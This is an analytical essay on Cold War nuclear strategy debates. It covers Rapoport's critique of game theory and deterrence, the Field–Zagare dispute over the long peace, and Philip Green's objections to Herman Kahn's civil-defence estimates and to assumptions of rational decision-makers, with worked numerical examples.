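Rapoport gathered his objections to the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). The book begins with a critique of theories of rational decision, then discusses the hazards of strategic thinking, and ends with a plea for understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?*, Burns (1965) thought the critical parts more significant than the plea.

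The first difficulty is assigning payoffs. To calculate an expected utility, an analyst has to know how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank. Nearly everyone ranks peace above the loss of ten cities, and the loss of ten above the loss of fifty. But losing fifty might be twice as bad as losing ten, or five times as bad, or so bad that the comparison has no meaning. Rapoport held that nobody can measure what a nation's survival is worth. The psychologist D. W. Harding, who reviewed his books for The New York Review of Books in 1970, made the related point that a number looks just as precise when the guess behind it is confused.

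The probabilities are just as doubtful. An insurance company can predict how many of its customers will die next year because it has records on many people. Rapoport accepted that kind of prediction and pointed out that no one could plan a city's traffic without it. But no such record exists for nuclear war between two particular governments, which would happen at most once.

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, had shown in "The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices" (1961) how to reason with such quantities without claiming to know them exactly, by asking how large a probability would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a government rates the loss from being struck first at 100, the loss from striking first at 40, because some enemy weapons would survive to retaliate, and the loss from continued peace at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will attack if the government waits.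 Waiting then has an expected loss of 100*p*, and striking first has a loss of 40 whatever the enemy intended. Striking first therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 0.4.

| Assumed cost of striking first | Striking first pays once the chance of being struck passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 0.7 |

A government that puts the chance of attack at 0.3 should strike if the first row is right and hold back if either of the others is. To choose among the rows, it would have to know how many enemy weapons would survive its strike and how bad the resulting losses would be compared with those from being struck. A study like Wohlstetter's can narrow down the number of surviving weapons, but no study can settle how bad the losses would be.

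The zero for peace is also open to dispute. A government that finds it hard to live beside its rival might count peace as a loss of 20. The expected loss from waiting is then 20 + 80*p*, and with the loss from striking still at 40, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. So a difference in political feeling can change the apparently technical answer.

The strategists had a good reply to at least part of this. Anything that makes a first strike worse for the attacker raises his threshold, wherever that threshold starts. Protecting the retaliatory force, the main practical lesson they drew, is therefore sensible whether the right figure is 10, 40 or 70. Rapoport's objection is much more damaging to advice about whether to strike in a particular crisis, where the answer depends entirely on the numbers.

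They could also answer that a probability need not be a frequency. A bettor who quotes odds on a single horse race is stating the strength of his belief, and one can check whether his beliefs are consistent with each other. That makes it legitimate to write down 0.3, but it doesn't give anyone a way to tell whether 0.3 is more accurate than 0.5. By 1964 the Soviet Union had had atomic weapons for fifteen years without using them against the United States. If the chance of war had been 20 per cent every year, the chance of fifteen years without war would have been only 3.5 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against a figure that high. With an annual chance of 5 per cent it would have been 46 per cent, and with 1 per cent it would have been 86 per cent, so the record barely distinguishes those two. Yet over the next thirty years, a 5 per cent annual chance gives a 79 per cent chance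 of war, and a 1 per cent annual chance gives 26 per cent. The calculation also treats every year as equally dangerous, which few people would have believed after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

### The wrong game

According to Harding's review, Rapoport also accused the strategists of oversimplifying international politics by treating it as a zero-sum game. Analyzing such games requires assuming that each player always finds the best move and that neither cares at all what happens to the other. An all-out war for survival may come close to meeting these conditions, but peacetime relations don't, even between enemies.

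As a criticism of Schelling, this is mistaken. Four years earlier, Schelling had written that pure conflict would arise in a war of complete extermination and "otherwise not even in war". He had also denied that winning means doing better than one's adversary. He drew a comparison with a labour dispute, where a successful strike does not ruin the employer and may never take place.

Rapoport's argument from the prisoner's dilemma is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone misreading the conflict. He applied the dilemma to disarmament, where each government does better to stay armed whatever the other does, although two disarmed countries would be at least as safe from each other as two armed ones and would save money. Rapoport doubted any definition of rational choice that leads both players to a result they both dislike. In his 1965 book with Albert Chammah, quoted by Simpson, he concluded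 that the paradox "forces a re-examination of our concept of rational decision".

He found the same fault in the advice on playing chicken. Kahn had suggested that a driver could win by tearing off his steering wheel and throwing it away where the other driver could see. This is good advice for one driver, but if both take it they crash. Rapoport added that in the nuclear version nearly everybody else is in the cars too.

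But the arms-race matrix has the weakness that Rapoport found in other people's matrices. The dilemma exists only if each government would rather be the only armed power than live in a disarmed world. A government that wanted only safety might well prefer general disarmament, and would then arm only because it distrusted the other. Inspection and better warning could solve that problem, which is also serious, but they wouldn't by themselves remove the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. Rapoport could not observe which kind of government was in Moscow any better than the strategists could.

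### Three hundred plays

He did, however, find out how people behave when an experimenter puts them in the dilemma. Pairs of students played for money and could not communicate. If both cooperated, both won money from the experimenter's fund. If both defected, both lost their own money. If only one defected, he won what the other lost. Rapoport and his colleagues varied the payoffs to make defection more or less tempting, and each pair played the game 300 times.

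According to Harding's review, more than half of the pairs of men were cooperating steadily by the end. Women cooperated less, for unclear reasons. Some players kept cooperating while the other player took their money, and this sometimes shamed or persuaded the other into cooperating. Persistent cooperation failed about two and a half times as often as it worked, although in some of the failures the exploiter had just begun to cooperate when the other player lost patience.

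These results look odd beside the standard theory. If both players know the 300th play is the last, each does best to defect on it, because nothing they do then can affect the future. Since both will defect on play 300, cooperating on play 299 can't earn goodwill, so each should defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier play, so two perfectly logical players who know each other to be logical would lose money 300 times in a row, while the students who locked in on cooperation ended up with more money.

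If the players don't know when the game will end, the theory allows cooperation. In the earlier arms race, each player gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both arm, and 5 for arming alone. Another round follows with probability *d*. If each player holds back until the other arms, and then arms forever, holding back brings an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). Arming now brings 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *d* is 0.5 or more. Tit for Tat, a milder rule of the same kind, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Rapoport submitted it to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, and it won both.

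The experiments' relevance to nuclear weapons depends on the decision. Governments set an arms budget every year and can respond to each other's budgets, so an arms race is a little like 300 plays. A first strike is different because the attacker does not expect another round in which the victim can teach him to cooperate. The students were also playing for small sums. The experiments support Rapoport's claim that people can escape the trap over time without outside enforcement, but give much less support to the hope that they would do so in a single crisis.

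Nor did he think they refuted game theory. In *Game Theory Defined*, Rapoport (1992) sharply distinguished normative theory, which deduces what a rational player should do from a definition of rationality, from descriptive theory, which tries to predict what people will do. Experiments can test only descriptive theory. Schelling had said something close to this in 1960. In a passage that Field (2014) quotes in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, he argued that the principles of successful play cannot be derived by pure deduction when interests are mixed, and complained that game theory was badly short of experiments. Rapoport was doing the experimental work that Schelling had asked for.

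### Conscience and the payoffs

The book's title refers to Rapoport's charge that strategic thinking shuts out conscience. He conceded that the strategists probably had ordinary human feelings in private life, but he objected to their role. A chess player cannot go on playing, he wrote, once he starts to think of the pieces as living souls who have more in common with each other than with the players. He also thought that contemporary strategists were trying to make war respectable again, as it had been among the professional armies of the eighteenth century, and that the intellectual difficulty of their subject helped them do it.

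The first-strike calculation illustrates this. The 40 assigned to striking first counts the attacker's own losses but not the millions of people he kills. Suppose the government adds 50 for them. The total rises to 90, and striking first is then the better choice only if the chance of being attacked is above 0.9. If the government also counts the people its retaliation would kill, this threshold falls, but it stays above the original 0.4 unless those deaths are weighted at more than 125. So an analyst who leaves the enemy's dead out of the matrix has made a moral decision, whether or not he noticed.

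Morton Davis, a mathematician at City College in New York who had written an introduction to game theory, objected in a letter that Harding answered in print. Davis argued that the theory takes players' attitudes as given, whether hostile or compassionate, and that anyone applying it must first check that the attitudes in the model match those of the real players. If players care about each other, he argued, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

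Davis was right about the mathematics, as one can show by having each government in the arms race give the other's payoff a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own. If the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 3*w* and arming is worth 5. If the other side arms, holding back is worth 5*w* and arming is worth 1 + *w*.

| Weight given to the other side's payoff | Best reply if the other holds back | Best reply if the other arms | Resulting game |
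|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Arm | Arm | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Arm | Hold back | Chicken |
| Above 2/3 | Hold back | Hold back | No dilemma |

Strong sympathy between the governments removes the dilemma, but moderate sympathy turns it into chicken, where the government that looks more determined gains the advantage. A little more conscience on each side would therefore not automatically make them safer. Neither strategic reasoning nor conscience alone would have led to this result, and it seems to be the kind of insight Rapoport valued game theory for. The calculation does assume that the two governments' payoffs can be added in the same units, which nobody knows how to do.

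Harding replied that a theory can hide moral assumptions by directing people's attention. Nearly all the textbook examples involve plain self-interest. He also thought game theory could not accommodate conflicts in which both sides learn and change what they want, as happens in almost any stable and honest marriage. Davis's defence therefore works better for the theory than for its users, who had to choose the payoffs in the cells and usually left out sympathy.

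Burns had asked in his title whether strategy and conscience must be separate, and some evidence from RAND suggests that they need not be. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), an archival study, looks at the political war games that RAND's Social Science Division ran in the mid-1950s, in which people sat in a room and played governments. Moral doubts came up during play. Many of the staff had fled the Second World War or lived through it, and they were not the cheerful madmen of *Dr. Strangelove*. This is evidence against Rapoport's general claim about what strategists could feel at work. But the study also treats the players' physical presence as important, in contrast to the computer games that soon followed. That is fairly close to what Rapoport feared, since people have fewer occasions for moral doubt when their method represents the other side as numbers.

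### Did the strategists use the method he attacked?

In 1964 Schelling reviewed Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience*, and Wohlstetter published "Sin and Games in America". Wohlstetter maintained that studies like his hardly used game theory. If he was right, most of Rapoport's book was about a method that the strategists did not practise.

RAND's mathematicians worked hard on game theory in the early years, but much less of that work reached the public argument about deterrence. According to Zagare's *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018), applications of game theory to national security all but disappeared from the international relations literature after Schelling's book came out in 1960, and did not return until the end of the 1970s. In his 1980 preface, Schelling recalls using a few two-by-two matrices in an article on arms control to show how Soviet and American attitudes to particular weapons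 might differ. The journal's editor made him remove them for fear of intimidating readers. By Schelling's account, only bits of jargon such as "payoffs" and "non-zero-sum game" had passed into policy journals.

Even *The Strategy of Conflict* was not game theory in the mathematician's sense. Rapoport reviewed it as an attempt to link the concepts of game theory with other ideas and so give decision-makers more definite advice. Luce (1961), who had introduced Rapoport to the prisoner's dilemma, thought that Schelling had added very little to the theory. He warned readers to be most careful with the most fascinating chapters, on limited war and surprise attack. Those chapters, he wrote, treated enormously complex problems in "pathetically simple terms." Philip Green was as suspicious of the strategists as Rapoport was, but in his *Dissent* essay, *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*,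 he conceded that Schelling's version of game theory was more impressive than the formal one.

Rapoport knew that real game theorists made only modest claims. He wrote that the hopeful forecasts about game theory as a military science came from the military profession and its fringes. He explained that rational calculation about conflict had such prestige that people could promote game theory as useful whether it was or not. Wohlstetter's denial does not refute this charge, because writers can benefit from a science's prestige without using its theorems. But the charge is also harder to prove, and quotations from *Strategy and Conscience* about the climate of the times do not prove it.

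Rapoport's objection about numbers doesn't depend on game theory, because Ellsberg's thresholds and the invented probabilities in Schelling's surprise-attack model belong to expected-value calculations, which don't require it. Strategists did publish the kind of calculation he was criticising. But Schelling used his figures to find out how a certain kind of fear works, and he didn't recommend any action based on a figure such as 0.2. The objection applies with full force only to someone who bases a policy on made-up figures.

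Rapoport's attack on zero-sum thinking did not apply to the best strategists, and his attack on measurement applied to some of them some of the time. His later criticism was more precise. In 1985 he attributed "this fixation on the zero-sum paradigm" to the military. He had already said in Hiroshima that professors of international relations sometimes recognised the force of the prisoner's dilemma, while the great powers' defence policies continued as before.

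Rapoport's own standard for debate can be used to judge his side of the quarrel. In what he called a genuine debate, a speaker may not present his case until he has stated his opponent's case to the opponent's satisfaction. He must also say under what conditions the opponent would be right. For example, the claim that white is black is true of a photographic negative. The two sides can then argue about whether those conditions hold, which people can often check. An early critic, in *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), accepted these principles for disputes between individuals but complained that Rapoport had fallen far short of them in commenting on the critic's own work. *Strategy and Conscience* seems open to the same complaint. Schelling could not have agreed that he regarded the Cold War as zero-sum, and Wohlstetter would not have recognised game theory as the basis of his studies.

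The rule also bears on the last part of the book, where Rapoport staged a debate between the best versions of American and Soviet ideology. By 1978 he no longer believed the conflict was mainly about ideology, and thought the rulers on both sides cared more about a global game of strategy. If he was right, it would have helped less than he had hoped in 1964 for the two sides to understand each other's ideals, and a good theory of the game would have mattered more.

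### Field, Zagare and the war that did not happen

Later scholars know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, which neither side could have known in 1964. Field, an economist, uses this fact against game theory. He starts from von Neumann, who favoured attacking the Soviet Union at once. Field argues that if governments are rational and care only about themselves, and if an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or his will to retaliate, then the confrontation is a prisoner's dilemma and each side should attack, the stronger to disarm its rival and the weaker to gain the benefit of surprise. Schelling wanted to defend deterrence against people who reasoned this way, but in Field's view the standard theory supported his opponents better than it supported him. Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war and refused it. Field concludes that deterrence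 worked because the people involved were not purely rational and self-regarding.

This would largely vindicate Rapoport, who had said that individually rational choice leads to disaster and that sane people must reason in another way. Zagare also cites the writer William Poundstone's view that von Neumann, if he pictured the superpowers as playing any game, probably pictured a zero-sum one. If so, the person most open to Rapoport's charge of zero-sum thinking would be the founder of game theory, rather than the fringe of the military profession.

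But Field has to assume that a government would rather fight and win a nuclear war than go on living in an armed peace. Without that preference, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking isn't the best choice in every case. In the threshold example, if the enemy is going to hold back, a government loses 0 by waiting and 40 by striking, so attacking is better only for a government that is afraid enough. Some American officials may have preferred war in 1950, when the Soviet Union had few weapons, but even a thoroughly selfish government need not.

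Zagare, a political scientist who builds formal models of deterrence, uses game theory to criticize the argument. He points out that even if the superpowers were in a prisoner's dilemma, neither would gain by moving first. If one state moved first and the other saw the move, the second would do best to attack whatever the first had done. Expecting this, the first would attack too, and both would end up in the same war as if they had moved together. Von Neumann's urgency must therefore have come from some other game, such as chicken, where moving first does help. Zagare also rejects Field's definition of rationality. In standard theory a rational player pursues whatever preferences he has, so Eisenhower was no less rational than the officers who wanted to attack.

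His own model adds something that the two-by-two matrix leaves out. Each state chooses whether to wait or attack, and if only one attacks, the other then chooses whether to retaliate or give in. Keep the ranking of the prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for winning, 3 for the status quo, 2 for war and 1 for losing. A state that has suffered an attack prefers war to losing, so it retaliates. A lone attack therefore never brings victory, only war, and once the players see this the choices become:

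| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Neither state can gain by attacking, so peace is a rational choice for two selfish governments, even though their preferences are the same ones that made war certain before. The chance to retaliate makes the difference, as strategists had been saying about second-strike forces since the 1950s.

The conclusion changes if A, having suffered an attack, would rather give in than fight, so that war ranks last and losing ranks third. If B attacks while A waits, B now wins and gets 4 instead of 3, and peace is no longer safe. Zagare needs only the order of the four outcomes, whereas Schelling's table also required how much each was worth, so much of Rapoport's criticism about measurement does not apply to Zagare. But the order depends on whether a government that has lost its cities would choose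 revenge over surrender, which no one can observe beforehand. Zagare claims only that there is at least one logically consistent game-theoretic explanation of the peace. He also already knew that the peace had lasted, so the agreement between his explanation and the record is weak evidence that the two governments reasoned in this way.

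## Green on Herman Kahn's civil-defence calculations

Zagare could explain the long peace by ranking four outcomes, without estimating how bad any of them was, but Herman Kahn's argument depended on quantities. Kahn held that a country that prepared for nuclear war could survive one and recover, and that its government could therefore take a firmer line abroad. Whether he was right depends on how many people would die, how ill the survivors and their children would be, and how fast they could rebuild. Philip Green thought Kahn had invented most of his numbers for these.

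### Why the survival figures mattered

In 1957 Kahn and about 20 colleagues at RAND began a study of shelters, evacuation and recovery. According to the abstract of RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), they hoped civil defence would give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation and its government more freedom of action in peacetime. Kahn developed the argument in lectures at Princeton, which he published in 1960 as *On Thermonuclear War*. The book sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter in *Herman Kahn* (2010), a selection of extracts for the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found.

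The second aim was more controversial. Kahn distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring an extreme provocation, such as an invasion of Western Europe. To deter an invasion, he argued, the United States would have to threaten to strike first, and Moscow would believe the threat only if Americans could expect to survive the reply. In June 1959 he told a congressional subcommittee that Europeans put the losses Americans would accept at between 2 and 20 million (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, 1959). The threat might therefore be credible if the war were expected to kill 10 million Americans, but it would not be at 90 million.

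Kahn's estimates bear on when a government should start a nuclear war as well as on how people might live through one. In Ellsberg's first-strike calculation, striking first is the better choice once the chance of an enemy attack passes 0.4. If civil defence cuts the loss from being struck first from 100 to 80, and the loss from striking first from 40 to 10, because shelters help most against an enemy whose force is already damaged, the threshold falls to 10/80, or about 0.13.

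### From the bomb to the recovered economy

Kahn's case is a chain of estimates that begins with physics. Frank Shelton, the technical director of the Defense Atomic Support Agency, told the same subcommittee that a ten-megaton bomb exploding on the ground would bring down brick apartment houses 7 miles away and blister bare skin at 25 miles. Kahn thought people could rely on figures like these, and that if analysts said a building would fall down, it very likely would.

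The later estimates are about what the survivors could do. Kahn gave Congress this summary of the study's findings for the 1960s:

| Problem | Kahn's estimate |
|---|---|
| Protecting people from an all-out surprise attack | Half the population with high confidence, a quarter with medium and a quarter with low |
| Radiation in the first months | Manageable even after severe attacks, with long stays in shelters and known methods of decontamination |
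| The economy after one year | About half the prewar level |
| Full economic recovery | 5 to 15 years |
| Genetic damage | Perhaps a thousand years of it, but only a fractional increase in birth defects in any one generation |

These estimates assume moderate civil-defence programmes, and the first also assumes reasonable military ones. They cover attacks of different sizes because Kahn wanted people to see how much nuclear wars could differ. His best-known table, "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states", runs from 2 million dead and a year of recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post by an admirer, treats this spread as Kahn's reason for keeping a war away from cities.

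A phrase such as "high confidence" is compatible with very different death tolls. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960. If high, medium and low confidence mean survival chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then 72 million people die. If they mean 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, then 45 million die. The difference of 27 million is larger than the whole range of losses that Europeans thought Americans would accept.

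The estimate for food is even rougher. By one alarming calculation, the fallout from 10 megatons of fission, spread evenly over American farmland, would make crops too radioactive by peacetime standards. Kahn multiplied the 10 megatons by ten to allow for decay and weathering, and by ten again because fallout lands unevenly, to get 1,000 megatons. If each of those tens could be anything from 3 to 30, the result could be anything from 90 to 9,000 megatons.

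Kahn then questioned the standard itself. He suggested that Americans after a war might accept 50 to 100 "strontium units" in their children, though he added that he was not a medical doctor. The unit measures radioactive strontium, which collects in bone. Physicists cannot calculate how much of it parents should tolerate, yet a looser limit makes more wars count as survivable.

Team members had spent an average of four months on all of this. Kahn admitted that they had "scarcely scratched the surface" of how the country would look five or ten years after a war, and that the uncertainties were large enough to leave survival itself in question. He still thought the results were far better than most people's intuitions.

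### Green's objections

Green listed the RAND report's root assumptions as the size of the attack, the numbers of dead and of genetic casualties, and the effects on economic institutions. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, he objected that Kahn had observed none of these things, since nobody had ever run a civil-defence programme in a nuclear war. Green allowed that assumptions could stand in for data if they seemed reasonable, but he found little reason to accept Kahn's. He called the forecasts of genetic damage "pollyannaish".

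Green also complained that Kahn hardly ever repeated a figure, and wrote that Kahn's estimates of the dead in a "likely" attack ranged from 2 to 90 million. The range itself is defensible, since 2 million might die in an attack on a few remote airfields and 90 million in an attack on unprotected cities, and Kahn meant to show that such wars differ. But to call any of them likely, he needed an argument about which war to expect. Without one, whether readers think a firm foreign policy is worth the risk will probably depend on which figure they remember.

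More broadly, Green called the analysis "non-replicable" because he could see no principle behind Kahn's choice of data in any given instance, so a second team would not know which figures to use.

In *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957), a RAND memorandum, Kahn and Irwin Mann had already distinguished three kinds of conclusion that analysts could offer. An intuitive judgment rests on someone's experience, and its steps stay hidden. A considered opinion sets out its reasoning, usually in numbers, so that readers have some chance of forming their own opinion from the same information. People will believe a scientific fact only if others can repeat the steps and get the same answer. Kahn and Mann warned that a considered opinion could be a long and misleading rationalisation of a position chosen beforehand, and that its value still depended on who held it.

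By these definitions Kahn was offering a considered opinion, and Green was holding it to the standard for a scientific fact. That answers the objection that Kahn's work was "non-replicable", but not the underlying complaint, because a considered opinion is better than a hunch only if readers can see how its author reached it. If Kahn did not explain why he used 2 million in one place and 90 million in another, he failed his own test. The estimates of blast damage pass it because an engineer could check them. The estimate of five to fifteen years for recovery would pass only if readers could trace it to particular assumptions about surviving factories, transport and workers.

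Green also asked why Kahn had not considered disarmament, which Green thought Kahn's own figures supported. This was unfair, because Kahn did discuss it. He argued that the great powers could easily hide hundreds of bombs, so total disarmament would give a huge advantage to whoever cheated, and he told Congress that shelters would protect a disarming country from blackmail. But arguing against disarmament is different from calculating its risks the way he had calculated the effects of a war. Green doubted that systems analysis could study even one policy adequately, let alone compare several.

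### Five recoveries at once

Green's most damaging evidence was a sentence from *On Thermonuclear War*. After describing the separate problems of the postwar world, Kahn wrote that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study". Green called this the most graphic example of self-declared inadequacy in the history of intellectual controversy.

An invented example shows why the omission matters. Suppose that a country recovers only if it meets five conditions:

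- enough safe food
- enough people fit to work
- working transport and power
- a currency that people accept
- a government that people obey

Suppose analysts study each of the five conditions separately and give it a 0.9 chance of being met. Each estimate sounds reassuring, but if the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

But each 0.9 comes from a separate study of a country with only one problem to solve. In a real war the problems would arrive together. Sick workers would repair railways slowly, and broken railways would deliver less food. If these strains left the first condition at 0.9 but lowered each of the other four to 0.7, the chance of recovery would be 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. Multiplying the five separate estimates would therefore overstate the chance of recovery, even though each study's arithmetic is correct.

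Interactions between the conditions can also make recovery more likely than it would be if they were independent. For example, all five might depend on whether the enemy attacks cities. If the chance that he spares cities is 0.9, and every condition succeeds when he does and fails when he doesn't, the chance of recovery is 0.9.

| Assumption | Chance of meeting all five conditions |
|---|---|
| All five succeed or fail together | 0.9 |
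| The five are independent | 0.59 |
| Each fails one time in ten, but never two at once | 0.5 |
| Strain lowers the last four to 0.7 | 0.22 |

So the same five studies are compatible with a country that will very probably recover and with one that very probably won't. Finding out which is right requires studying the links between the conditions, which Kahn's team left out. Kahn acknowledged to Congress that his calculations were more likely to be underestimates than overestimates, because they obviously did not include the effects he had overlooked.

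One of the missing interactions is between blast and fire. Shelton told the subcommittee that a house near an explosion might be both blown down and on fire. Twenty years later, analysts still had no accepted method for calculating combined injuries. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979, reprinted on the website Atomic Archive), which the Office of Technology Assessment produced at the request of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, explains that analysts usually counted only the effect most likely to kill people at a given distance. This shortcut seemed fairly accurate for immediate deaths, but less so for later ones.

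*The Effects of Nuclear War* largely supported Green on recovery. It described the questions of how fast recovery would be, and even whether it was possible, as ones that "seem to be beyond calculation". Kahn had published an estimate two decades earlier that recovery would take 5 to 15 years.

James Nicoll (2014) noticed a related omission in *On Thermonuclear War* in his otherwise appreciative review, *I am not going to explain how much of my courtship doctrine*. Kahn's discussion of past and future world wars includes a line for "unexpected operational gaps" in the historical periods but not in the future ones. Nicoll thought that people who had always overlooked some of the effects of new weapons would probably keep doing so, even if they paid RAND to think hard about them.

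### James Newman's moral attack

The best-known attack on the book was of a different kind. James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed it there in 1961. *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1963) quotes him as accusing Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and calling the book "a moral tract on mass murder". It also notes that Ralph Lapp, another writer on nuclear weapons, had classified Kahn as a supporter of disarmament.

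Green objected that Kahn's plans rested on figures nobody had reason to believe, whereas Newman objected to planning for nuclear war at all. If Kahn had had perfect data on casualties and recovery, Green would have lost much of his case against the calculation, but Newman's objection would still have stood. Someone who rejects Newman's view because they think planning for nuclear war is a duty has a particular reason to care whether Green is right, since lives would depend on the figures.

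Kahn had a good answer to Newman. Refusing to distinguish a war that would kill 20 million people from one that would kill 100 million is not obviously more humane. He used shock to make people look at rates as well as horrors. As Nicoll describes it, he would ask an audience to imagine that 1 per cent of babies were born with serious defects because of a war, wait for the horrified reaction, and then reveal that the peacetime rate was already higher. The comparison puts the number in proportion, but it does not show whether a government may cause the additional cases.

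Newman's kind of worry also has a practical side that the charge of bloodthirstiness obscures. If leaders believe that their country can survive a nuclear war, they may take more risks that could lead to one. Kahn accepted the premise and thought the result was useful. He told Congress that even a modest civil-defence programme would make a strong foreign policy "more rational" by reducing the immediate risks. This connects the moral objection to Green's, because a government that took such risks would be relying on Kahn's recovery estimates.

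### Kahn's defence of rough numbers

Kahn replied to his critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) and elsewhere. He mainly argued that governments will decide about bombs, shelters and threats whether or not anyone calculates. Officials who refuse to estimate casualties still act on some belief about them, and because they never state that belief, nobody can correct it.

Kahn defended his use of numbers in the preface to *On Thermonuclear War*, arguing that even an intuition can be communicated accurately only in quantities. He knew that this might give an appearance of great certainty, and said that he had taken care to write "could", "may" and "about" with some frequency. A reader can dispute "5 to 15 years" more easily than "eventually". Kahn also warned that the results of attacks were "not really mathematically predictable", and blamed laymen and narrow professionals for treating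 them as a simple engineering problem.

In the 1962 book Kahn also compared his simplified models of war to those of physicists, who isolate a few interesting features of the world and calculate with them. He wrote that such models help people define terms and see elementary principles. The reviewer in New Left Review thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. He accepted Kahn's central thesis about civil defence, but only because it was a matter of degree. If everyone moved to the moon, he pointed out, a nuclear war on earth would cause very few casualties.

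People trusted the physicists' models because experiments could show when they were wrong. Experiments could also correct part of Kahn's chain of calculations. In a Nevada test in 1953, officials exposed three miniature wooden houses to the heat of a nuclear explosion. The neglected house with rubbish in its yard burned to the ground, while the well-painted one in a clean yard was only scorched. Results like these could correct a wrong guess about fire, but no test could show how long an economy takes to recover after losing its largest cities. Writing down an estimate of "5 to 15 years" allowed critics such as Green to ask for its basis, but criticism alone could not supply a better estimate.

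Kahn's defence of his calculations is strongest when they are used to compare options. *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimates that an all-out attack aimed partly at the population would kill 60 to 88 per cent of Americans if people stayed where they were, and 28 to 51 per cent after an evacuation. These numbers deserve little confidence, but even the highest estimate with evacuation is lower than the lowest without it. As in the bomber-base study, the ranking can hold even when the quantities are very uncertain, provided that the enemy gives people time to leave.

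Kahn's actual budget request was modest too. He asked Congress for an extra $500 million. Of this, $100 million would buy radiation meters and $150 million would go on finding and supplying fallout shelters in existing buildings. Another 30 to 40 per cent would pay for research and planning, which he wanted the government to finish before it decided on any programme costing billions. He called the dollar figures "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He wrote that he was prepared to defend them as a citizen, voter and taxpayer, but had to concede as an analyst that the documentation was incomplete.

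Kahn thought that some inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives. Using the lower figure, if there is only a 5 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance that the measures work, the expected saving is 20 million × 0.05 × 0.1, or 100,000 lives, at a cost of $5,000 each. The money would therefore have been well spent even if Kahn had been badly wrong about nearly everything.

That calculation assumes that civil defence does not change the chance of war. Suppose a war would kill 90 million Americans without preparations and 70 million with them. At a 5 per cent chance of war, expected deaths without preparations are 4.5 million. If preparations make the government bolder and raise the chance of war to 6.5 per cent, expected deaths rise to 4.55 million (70 million × 0.065), even though the shelters work exactly as planned. Kahn instead expected civil defence to lower the chance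 of war by discouraging Soviet provocations. Deciding between these possibilities requires a judgment about how leaders in Washington and Moscow would behave, which better figures for fallout or economic recovery would not have settled.

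## Philip Green on rational decision-makers and strategic expertise

Green's dispute with Kahn over shelters came down to whether a better-protected government would take more risks, which nobody could say. Green thought the rest of deterrence theory depended on similar questions, which the strategists had answered by assumption. He first made this case in the *Dissent* essay *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* in January 1964, and expanded it in *Deadly Logic* (1966). He wrote that the book began with "a feeling of strangeness" that came from a long study of the strategists' writings. Columba Peoples quotes the remark in a chapter of *Strategy in the Contemporary World* (Baylis, Wirtz and Gray, 2019) that presents Green and Rapoport as the most notable critics of the period. Rapoport had mainly asked whether anyone could fill in a payoff matrix, while Green asked whether governments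 behave like the players in game theory at all, and what happens to a democracy when a few of its citizens claim to have a science of survival.

### What leaders would have to be like

Game theorists define rationality formally, but in Green's reading, Schelling and Kahn relied on a looser everyday notion. Green took his account of that notion from Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wrote about how leaders' surroundings affect foreign policy. In this everyday sense, assuming that a leader is rational also means assuming that he sees his situation roughly as it is and that the analyst sees it in much the same way.

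Green argued that deterrence needs more than rational leaders. A leader may rationally pursue re-election, an alliance or a revolution and still run risks that no deterrence theorist would advise. For deterrence to work, Green wrote, most decision-makers in all the major nuclear powers must, most of the time, act rationally towards the ends of a deterrence policy "and no other ends". They must also know what such a policy requires them to know. He called this a heroic assumption, and added that no theorist had published any evidence that one could predict such consistent behaviour better than by tossing a coin.

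Green doubted that governments act as rational decision-makers. In his view, even at its most rational, the American government was divided between rival ideas of the national interest. Cold War pressures also distorted what leaders knew. Around 1960 many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Green also distrusted the idea that politics is a series of decisions, because events may settle a matter long before anyone formally decides it.

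A government can also make calculations that are sensible in the short run but foolish in the long run. Green's example was the American decision to build a first-strike capability that the Soviets supposedly could not match. If they couldn't, he reasoned, their next logical step would be to develop some new weapon that threatened America's retaliatory force again. Officials on both sides would have made a defensible choice at each step, yet both countries would be less secure.

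Much depends on the phrase "most of the time". Suppose two governments go through ten dangerous crises, and each makes one critical decision in each crisis. If every decision has a 95 per cent chance of matching what deterrence theorists assume, the chance that all 20 match is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Most lapses do not start wars, however. If one in fifty does, each decision carries a 0.1 per cent risk of war, and the chance of getting through all 20 without war is about 98 per cent. The force of Green's objection therefore depends on how often a lapse would start a war, and he had no more evidence about that than the strategists did.

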